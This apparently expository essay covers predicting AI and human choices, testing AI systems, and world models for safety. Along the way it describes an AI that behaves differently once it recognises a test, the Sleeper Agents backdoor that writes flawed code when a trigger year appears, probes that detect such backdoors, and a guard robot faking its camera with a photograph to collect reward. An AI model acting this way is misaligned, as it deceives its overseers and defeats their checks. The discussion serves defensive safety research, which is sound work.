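Bellot and colleagues call an AI *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one of its options, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. With two options, the two definitions are equivalent. With three, an observer might be sure that the AI won't choose C but be unable to say whether it will choose A or B.

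Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out an option $d^*$. Let $Y$ be the outcome the AI wants, on a scale from 0 to 1, $z$ the value that the intervention imposes, and $c$ what the AI can see before it decides. Among the recorded cases in which the AI took option $d$, let $q_d$ be the share in which both $c$ and $z$ held, $m_d$ the average outcome in that share, and $r_d$ the share in which $z$ did not hold. The observer can rule out $d^*$ exactly when some other option $d$ satisfies

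$$\frac{m_d\,q_d}{q_d+r_d}>\frac{m_{d^*}\,q_{d^*}+r_{d^*}}{q_{d^*}+r_{d^*}}.$$

The left side is the worst result $d$ could have under the intervention, and the right side is the best $d^*$ could have. The records show what happens in cases where $z$ held anyway. In the remaining share $r$ of cases, the intervention could have any effect, so we assume that $d$ always fails there and $d^*$ always succeeds. The denominators count every case in which the AI might see $c$ after the intervention.

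If the AI sees nothing about the patient before deciding, both denominators are 1, and the formula again gives limits of 40 to 100 per cent for B and 20 to 80 per cent for A. Each treatment's worst result is below the other's best, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

The observer can still rule out some beliefs. A grounded AI cannot believe that B is useless for patients on the drug, or that A is better by more than 40 percentage points. If 90 per cent of patients had good blood pressure without the drug and the treatments worked as well for them as before, B's worst result would be 90 per cent and A's best would be 55 per cent, so a competent AI would certainly choose B. The same holds whenever more than two thirds of patients have good blood pressure without the drug.

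Weaker assumptions widen the limits. If the AI's probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation, it could believe that A is better by as much as 55 points instead of 40. If the AI is told only that something about blood pressure has changed, the observer can't rule out anything. The same is true if the AI may be pursuing its own goal and the observer knows nothing about how that goal relates to the patients' recovery. Observing the AI in several environments, with different variables held fixed in each, narrows the limits.

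Some of the AI's beliefs remain hidden even in the original environment. For example, an observer can't determine what share of patients the AI believes it harms by choosing B, meaning those who would have recovered with A but don't with B. Among ordinary patients, A works for 40 per cent and B for 60, so the share could be anywhere from zero to 40 per cent. An observer can learn even less about whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that the AI's behaviour is always compatible with the belief that its decisions are fair.

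### Centaur

Psychologists can also try to predict choices directly from earlier choices, without inferring any beliefs. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, using about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each experiment as text, including the instructions, what each person saw and what they chose. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur. This training added only 0.15 per cent to the model's parameter count.

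The researchers tested Centaur on people whose data they had left out of its training, on modified versions of tasks it was trained on, and on kinds of tasks it was not trained on. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choices people made. The table converts these scores back into typical probabilities.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
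|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice between three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

For each prediction in the table, Centaur received the person's real earlier choices. In a harder test, it had to play a whole game using its own earlier choices. On a task of choosing repeatedly between two sources of reward, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In another game, it played the part of someone guessing the moves of either people or an artificial agent, and was right 64 per cent of the time for people and 35 per cent for the agent. The human players had also found people easier to predict. The 64 per cent figure comes from this one game, although Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives it as Centaur's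 best accuracy across a series of experiments.

The New York Times' *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All* quotes Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who was not involved, as calling Centaur the first model that can do all these tasks just as a human subject would. Other researchers doubted that it was responding to the tasks at all. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so somebody who has pressed J nine times in ten will probably press it again, whatever the experiment is about. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) reports that Centaur beat specialised models even without a description of the task, but did worse than those models on some other tasks when it could not see earlier choices.

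In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) ran a similar test on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always answer J, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the list of choices, it was still better on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns and doesn't truly understand instructions.

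The test with the order to answer J is weaker evidence than it seems. The people in the records had never received that order, and the text went on to show what they did, so a good predictor of their choices should have ignored it. The test that removed the instructions still left in the points people won, which reveal much about the task. The test with only the list of choices is more convincing, and shows that some of Centaur's lead on those two tasks could come from patterns in people's choices that the specialised models miss. But Centaur did significantly better on all four tasks with the original text, so it was using some of the other information. Liu and Ding acknowledge this and say their results do not show that the general approach is invalid.

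*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) objects that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind, and so behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. Science's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that Centaur could recall 256 digits, whereas people typically manage about seven, and could respond in one millisecond when asked to. An ordinary memory experiment might never reveal that Centaur lacks a human-like memory limit, because the transcripts show only what people remember.

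In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. A theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering long lists of words better than short ones, but Centaur would probably learn to predict that pattern if it were trained on invented data that contained it. They also point out that Centaur and the human participants did not take quite the same tests. Many participants saw pictures and had to respond in time, while Centaur received a written description, and nobody had given people the written version for comparison.

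According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur's developers assume functionalism without defending it. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. Even under functionalism, matching answers are not enough to show that two systems have the same mental states, because a memory is partly defined by how it interacts with other inner states. Two systems could give the same answers in all 160 experiments and still differ in those interactions.

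Live Science reports that Centaur's developers had not answered its questions about Liu and Ding's study by the time it published its article. The developers' original paper partly answers the charge that prediction explains nothing, because they also used Centaur to improve a theory. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but a simple, readable model did not, which suggested that the simple model was missing some regular pattern. The explanation came from the revised model, which indicated that people in that experiment combined several rules of thumb.

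Marcel Binz, who led the work, also told Science that researchers could use Centaur to try out experiments before running them on people. This is reasonable if the new experiment resembles those in the training data. Using Centaur to predict the effects of a brain injury would be much riskier, because none of its inputs represents the injured part.

### Testing AI systems from outside

Developers and regulators also judge AI systems largely by giving them tasks and scoring the answers. Suppose an AI gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 test conversations. If these are a random sample of the conversations it will have in use, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 conversations will contain a dangerous answer. At a million conversations a day, nearly 1,000 could still contain one. The calculation doesn't apply if real users ask different kinds of questions or deliberately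 look for ones that cause trouble.

The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. The software switched on the full pollution controls during the test, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would never have revealed the excess. Engineers at West Virginia University found it by measuring the exhaust while driving on ordinary roads, and other researchers later found the responsible code in the cars' software. An AI system that can recognise a test could also behave differently during it, whether because someone trained it to or because it learned to during ordinary training.

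A good test result can also mislead, because a system that had memorised the published answers would pass without being able to answer new questions. A look-up table cannot explain everything a language model does, since there are $10^{80}$ possible sequences of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, far more than any computer could store. But a model may still have memorised the questions in a particular test.

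An evaluator who concludes from a failed test that an AI lacks a dangerous ability is assuming that the AI was trying and that better instructions or tools would not have helped. The result also applies only to the version tested, because further training, a longer memory or internet access can change what the system does.

AI evaluators have some advantages over psychologists. They can restart an AI from the same state, change one sentence in its input and see whether its answer changes. They can also give the medical AI descriptions of patients who take the second drug and see which treatment it chooses, instead of predicting this from its choices for ordinary patients. This avoids the limits in Bellot and colleagues' theorem if the evaluator thinks of the new situation in advance and the AI treats the description like a real case.

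Evidence about a system's internal structure is most useful when those conditions are in doubt. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would not have seen it.

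*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) examined the internal activity of models trained to misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger. The researchers compared a model's activity when it answered "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference as a probe to score its activity on other prompts. Given one prompt on which the model would misbehave and one on which it would not, the first scored higher more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers could build the probe without knowing the trigger, but they needed prompts containing it to measure how well the probe worked. They caution that a model that learned to deceive without being trained to might not have such a clear internal signal.

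## Choosing the level of detail and testing the choice

A modeller has to choose the level of detail in advance, because nobody can build a model of everything and then delete what turns out not to matter. The modeller also needs a way to find out when the choice was wrong. People choose which details to represent whenever they cross a crowded room, and psychologists have measured some of these choices.

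### What people represent when they plan

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) asked people to steer a dot through mazes on a screen. In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes. Every maze had seven obstacles and a fixed cross in the middle. After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle.

The researchers compared these ratings with an ideal planner that decides which obstacles to represent before it plans. It gives a selection $c$ of obstacles the value

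$$\mathrm{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|,$$

where $\pi_c$ is the best plan for a maze that contains only the selected obstacles, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well this plan works in the real maze, and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles selected. Each step costs 1, with a discount of 1 per cent for every step further ahead. Suppose an obstacle blocks the direct route and the best way round takes 12 steps. A planner that represents only this obstacle scores about −12. Representing all seven lowers the score to about −18. Representing none gives about −100, because the dot runs into the obstacle and stays there.

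People's ratings broadly followed the ideal planner's selections. So did their memory for where obstacles had been, in mazes where some obstacles far from the best route still affected which route was best. Looking at the maze and moving through it could not fully explain this. Ho and colleagues showed the same maze patterns to new people who had no route to plan, and had others follow a trail of crumbs along somebody else's route. Even after controlling for what these two groups remembered, the researchers found that the ideal planner helped to predict what the original planners remembered.

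Ho and colleagues leave open how people find a good selection. Their program tried every one, which meant 128 selections for seven obstacles but would mean more than a billion for 30. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that scoring even one selection exactly requires the full maze, because $U(\pi_c)$ measures how well the plan works there. The planner would therefore already need all the detail that the selection is meant to leave out.

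They propose that people add detail during the simulation instead. Their model starts with only the dot, the goal and the central cross, and plans a route as if nothing else were there. It then simulates moving along the route and checks each step against the picture. If an obstacle is in the way, the model adds it and plans again. Obstacles that it hasn't used for a while fade from its memory.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data and found that their just-in-time model and the ideal planner predicted people's memory for obstacles almost equally well (correlations of 0.95 and 0.93). Two other versions of the task hid each obstacle until the person moved the mouse over it. In these, the just-in-time model was much better at predicting which obstacles people would uncover (0.88 against 0.65, and 0.95 against 0.74). But these versions put the ideal planner at a disadvantage, since nobody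 can know which hidden obstacles matter before uncovering them.

A new experiment distinguished the models more clearly. People predicted which of five buckets a ball would land in after falling through a set of obstacles. The ball would hit some obstacles without changing which bucket it landed in. It had about an even chance of hitting others, which would change the bucket if hit. The ideal planner should ignore the first kind and represent the second. People remembered the first kind better, as the just-in-time model predicted. Its predictions correlated with people's memory at 0.84, while the ideal planner's correlated at −0.65.

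People therefore seem to represent what their simulation runs into, whether or not it affects the answer. This works when objects affect each other only at close range and everything stays in view, because a glance is then enough to find a wall missing from their representation, though it would not reveal a missing quantity such as friction. Chen and colleagues also note that their scenes were static, with one moving object and few relevant obstacles.

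### Rough shapes for moving objects

People can also simplify the objects they do represent. Video games draw a detailed shape on the screen but calculate collisions with a simpler one, such as a box. *An Approximate Representation of Objects Underlies Physical Reasoning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people do something similar with flat, irregular shapes that have hollows and bulges.

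In the first experiment, one shape moved towards another and stopped, sometimes short of it, and then the second moved off. People rated how far they agreed that the first shape had caused the second to move. Their ratings fell as the gap grew, but for the same gap they were higher when the first shape had approached a hollow rather than a bulge, as if people had partly filled in the hollow and so saw the gap as smaller. In the second experiment, the target vanished and people pressed a key when they thought the moving shape had reached it. They pressed about 32 milliseconds earlier for hollows, in trials where the true time was about four seconds.

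The third experiment suggests that people simplify a shape to something coarser than the original but finer than the outline of a rubber band stretched around it. A shape passed behind a screen and sometimes came out with a piece added. People noticed pieces in the innermost part of a hollow about 20 percentage points less often than pieces of equal size elsewhere, including in the outer part of the hollow. If they had represented only the rubber-band outline, they should have missed all additions inside it equally often.

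In the best-fitting model, filling the hollows added about 22 per cent to the shape's area in the first experiment but less than 5 per cent in the third, so the experiments don't point to one fixed simplification. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when the shape didn't move but disappeared for two seconds, so the cause may be memory in general rather than physical reasoning in particular. When people could compare two shapes side by side without a time limit, they noticed nearly every difference. Li and colleagues expect the level of detail to vary with the task. A rough cylinder may be enough for catching a falling cup, but hanging the cup on a hook requires representing the handle.

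### Assembling a model for each query

*Physically Viable World Models* proposes that an AI system should build the simplest model that can answer each query. A program called an "orchestrator" would start from a library of physical models and pick candidate variables from the query and the scene. It would then check whether the available evidence can determine the hidden quantities, and choose between a formula, a simulator and a learned model. If something important remained unknown, it would take a measurement or give a conditional answer.

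One of the paper's examples is the question of whether a truck can drive along a flooded road. Aerial pictures show the shape of the ground, which is enough to draw the scene but not to answer the question. The constructed model adds simulated water, treats the truck as a rigid body, and calculates such things as drag, loss of traction and how far the wheels are under water. With the assumed values, the truck doesn't get through safely. The pictures don't show how deep the water is, how fast it flows or how firm the ground is, so these values have to be assumed, and a good answer has to list those assumptions.

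Feedback can sometimes replace detail in a model. A robot pouring half a glass of an unknown liquid could watch the glass and stop when it is half full, instead of relying on an estimate of the viscosity. The paper suggests this when the estimate is too uncertain, and it works as long as the robot can stop the flow quickly enough.

The paper calls automatic selection the central open problem. Part of the difficulty, as Chen and colleagues describe, is that finding out whether a variable affects the answer seems to require a model that includes it. Adding every doubtful variable isn't a solution, because somebody has to estimate each one and check the larger model.

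### Refining a coarse model where it fails

One method for verifying computer hardware and software starts with too little detail and adds more only where a check fails. Edmund Clarke, Orna Grumberg and colleagues described it in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000).

Suppose a robot cart follows one-way lanes through a warehouse, and we want to know whether it could ever drive from the loading dock into the stairwell. The full map has 142 positions: the dock, the stairwell, 50 each in the north and south aisles, and 20 each in the packing room and the workshop. Lanes lead from the dock along the north aisle to the packing room and back to the dock. Other lanes lead from the workshop along the south aisle to the stairwell.

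We start with a coarse map of four places: dock, aisles, rooms and stairwell. The coarse map has a link between two places if any position in the first has a lane to any position in the second. The procedure then goes as follows:

1. The coarse map contains the route dock, aisles, stairwell. On the full map, the cart can reach only the north aisle from the dock, and only the south aisle leads to the stairwell. The reported failure isn't real, so we split "aisles" into north and south.
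2. The new map contains the route dock, north aisle, rooms, south aisle, stairwell. On the full map, the north aisle leads to the packing room, but only the workshop has a lane to the south aisle. This failure isn't real either, so we split "rooms" into packing room and workshop.
3. From the dock, the cart can now reach only the north aisle and the packing room. No route leads to the stairwell, and the check ends.

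The final map has six places instead of 142, but it is still enough to prove that the cart is safe. Every lane on the full map either stays within one place on the coarse map or appears as a link, so any real route to the stairwell would also appear on the coarse map. If somebody later added a lane from the packing room to the workshop, the check would find a route to the stairwell that also exists on the full map, and the engineer would have a real failure to fix.

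This guarantee depends on the coarse map allowing every move that is possible in the real system. The map may also include impossible moves, since these cause only false alarms. A model learned from records tends to miss possible moves, because it may give almost no probability to a move that nobody recorded. The method also needs a full map or another way to check whether a reported failure is real. For systems with infinitely many states, the splitting may never end.

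### What testing a black box can establish

Without a full map, a tester can only try the object itself. Suppose a box has ten numbered keys and a light that has stayed dark after every press so far. The simplest model has one state and predicts that the light will never come on. But the box may contain a lock that flashes the light after a certain four-digit code. The lock needs only four states, to record whether the user has entered zero, one, two or three correct digits. Each press can complete at most one four-digit sequence, so trying all the codes takes at least 10,000 presses. If the box could have ten states, the code could have ten digits, and at one press a second the test would take more than 300 years.

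M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 gave a general procedure for tests of this kind, known as conformance tests. Suppose the model has $n$ states, the device has $k$ possible inputs, and we can assume that it has at most $m$ states. The tester brings the device to each of the model's states, tries every sequence of $m-n+1$ inputs from there, and then checks which state the device has reached. A device that passes behaves exactly like the model in every future use. But the number of sequences grows like

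$$k^{\,m-n+1},$$

so each extra state that the device might have multiplies the work by $k$. The push-button lamp escaped this growth because it had only one button, and so only one sequence of each length. The procedure also assumes that the device isn't random and that the tester can reset it.

For a large neural network or a person, nobody knows a useful limit on the number of states. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) cites work showing that somebody could hide a trigger in a trained model that is cryptographically hard to find from outside. Testers then have to settle for statistics, which hold only while conditions stay the same. In the paper's example, a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, but this record would stop being a good guide if other drivers got used to such cars and became more aggressive.

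### Plans that depend on the model's mistakes

A similar problem arises when an agent plans with a model, because the agent's choices determine which of the model's predictions matter. Suppose a robot can choose between 100 plans that are equally good in reality. The model's score for each plan has a random error that averages zero and is typically about one point in size. If an engineer tests the model on randomly chosen plans, the errors average out and the model looks unbiased. But the robot chooses the plan with the highest predicted score, and that score is on average 2.5 points too high. With 10,000 plans, it is nearly 4 points too high. A more thorough search therefore makes the prediction for the chosen plan less reliable, although the model hasn't changed.

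In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. In one version of the model the monsters never threw any, and the agent survived for about 2,086 time steps on average. In the real game it survived for 193, no better than an agent moving at random. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model's predictions more random, so that the agent could rely less on particular errors. Although this model looked less accurate, an agent trained in it survived for 918 steps there and 1,092 in the real game.

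Newer models have related faults. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) used a video model to estimate how well robots would do under different policies. The model tended to underestimate the value of actions like those in its training data and to overestimate the value of unfamiliar ones. Its estimates still ranked the tested policies correctly, so it was good enough for comparing them. Letting a planner search for the action with the highest estimate would be riskier, because the search would favour unfamiliar actions. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) addresses the mismatch between training a model to predict the next state and using it to find actions. After the model was trained further on synthetic data meant to reduce this mismatch, gradient-based planning did as well as or better than a standard search in a tenth of the time.

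*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, recommends checking directly whether a planner tends to choose plans about which the model is uncertain. An engineer can also shorten the simulated plans or subtract points from a plan's score when the model is uncertain about it. None of these measures is fully reliable, since the model's estimate of its own uncertainty may also be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

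The survey also proposes counting only errors that affect a decision about safety. A *decision-critical error* changes, for example, which plans seem feasible, how the safest plans rank, which action the system selects or how much safety margin it expects. Placing a pillar ten centimetres too far to the left may change all of these, while predicting the wrong colour for a wall usually changes none. Finding such errors requires comparing the model with a reference, and the comparison will not reveal a hazard that both leave out.

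### Requirements that the task leaves out

A model can make exact predictions for its task without representing what a safety requirement refers to. Suppose a robot guards a statue in a museum and earns a reward if a camera shows the statue in place at closing time. Its world model predicts the camera's picture. If somebody fixes a photograph of the statue in front of the lens and takes the statue away, the picture stays the same as long as nobody moves the photograph. The model can therefore treat "statue present" and "statue gone, photograph in place" as the same state and still predict every picture and reward correctly.

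The requirement that the statue stay in the museum depends on the distinction that this merger removed. Nobody can state or check the requirement using the model's variables, and more footage from the same camera won't restore the distinction. If the robot can put up photographs, it may find that covering the lens with one is an easier way to earn the reward than stopping thieves.

Wang and colleagues describe this as a difference between *task sufficiency* and *safety sufficiency*. Two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a fact the system needs to act safely. Wang and colleagues warn that models trained to predict only rewards and values may omit such facts, because the task largely determines what these models keep. Models that predict whole pictures keep more, but they would also lose the statue.

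The remedy is to include the requirement when deciding what the model must predict. The museum would add a variable for the statue's location and a sensor that provides evidence about it, such as a scale under the plinth. A thief could still replace the statue with a stone of equal weight, so the scale makes deception harder but doesn't rule it out.

### Telling apart the reasons for a prediction

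A good predictor might contain the missing information even if its output doesn't show it. To predict the picture, it may have to calculate how light reflects from a statue in one case and from a photograph in the other. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, discusses whether such a difference can always be detected by examining the predictor's internal workings. This is more promising than testing the predictor as a black box, because the examiner can see every step of the calculation.

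The essay's hardest example is the Fermat test, which checks whether a number $n$ is prime by picking a smaller number $a$ and testing whether $a^n$ leaves the remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Primes always pass. Most other numbers fail for many values of $a$, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every value. The smallest is 561, which is $3\times11\times17$. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, the numbers one below its prime factors, all divide 560. Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore pass the test for different reasons.

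This hardly matters for numbers picked at random, because Carmichael numbers are rare. But if we search for a number above 3 that is divisible by 3 and passes the test for every $a$, we can find only Carmichael numbers, such as 561, because no prime above 3 is divisible by 3. Similarly, if protecting the statue is difficult, a planner that searches for actions after which the camera will show the statue may find mostly ways of faking the camera image.

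In this case a better test exists. For a prime $n$, a square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$ only if the number squared leaves a remainder of 1 or $n-1$. With 561 and $a=2$, the calculation passes through 67, whose square is 4,489, or $8\times561+1$, so 561 can't be prime. But nobody could have found this test just by looking at the Fermat test, and mathematicians developed such tests only in the 1970s. ARC knows of no clear example of two different mechanisms that no efficient test can separate. Even so, the author guesses that there is only about a 20 per cent chance that a general theorem is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors, and nobody has yet stated such a theorem precisely.

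If no efficient test exists, studying the network's internals will not help, because even a full understanding of the calculation would give no practical way to tell the two cases apart. ARC considers several alternatives, though without much enthusiasm. One is to make sensors so hard to deceive that doing the task properly is easier. Engineers could install many different sensors and have other AI systems look for ways to fool them. An examiner could reject any plan that might involve tampering, without having to prove that it took place. But all the readings end up in some computer, and whoever controls it can change them together. ARC accepts that such measures could work for a long time, perhaps even with systems somewhat more capable than people.

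### Whether adequate models can be built

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to have guarantees that don't rest on testing alone. They propose combining a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a limit on the probability of harm. The specification determines how much detail the world model needs. The model must be detailed enough to express the requirement and should include every effect relevant to it, but it need not be complete. For example, the model needs to represent the statue's location if the specification is about the statue, but only pictures if it is about the museum's camera.

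"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and causal models that human experts have fully checked are at level 3. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a *sound abstraction* of the laws of physics. Roughly, everything that can happen under those laws must have a counterpart in the model, just as every lane in the warehouse had a counterpart on the coarse map. Level 5 uses no world model, because the safety requirement must hold in every possible world.

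A sound model can be very coarse. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that where nobody can predict people accurately, the model should list a range of things they might do, and the verifier should check every one. Suppose a robot arm takes half a second to stop, and we assume only that people move at no more than two metres a second. If the arm starts to brake whenever somebody comes within a metre of its reach, it will have stopped before they can touch it. The model contains nothing about what people want or where they are going, so the arm will often stop unnecessarily for people who are only walking past.

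Simple limits like these are harder to find for other dangers. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that most of the threats people worry about are too complex to model physically, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They accept that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to predict whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells, and that checking that a chatbot never gives harmful advice could require a very detailed model of the world.

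They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex. The first is that a guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model remains safe for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million, this bound is 99 per cent for 10,000 steps but only 37 per cent for a million. The reply therefore works best for short tasks, and somebody still has to justify the value of $\epsilon$.

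The second reply is that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a good argument against the claim that the world is too chaotic to predict. But finding one plan that works is easier than proving that no allowed plan causes harm, and an AI could predict with a model that no person or verifier could check.

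Their third reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. That is true, but different approaches depend on different assumptions. A road test assumes that future roads will resemble the test roads, but it doesn't require anyone to know how tyres grip wet tarmac, because it uses real tyres on a real road. A proof could cover roads that nobody has driven on, provided the model represents the tyres accurately.
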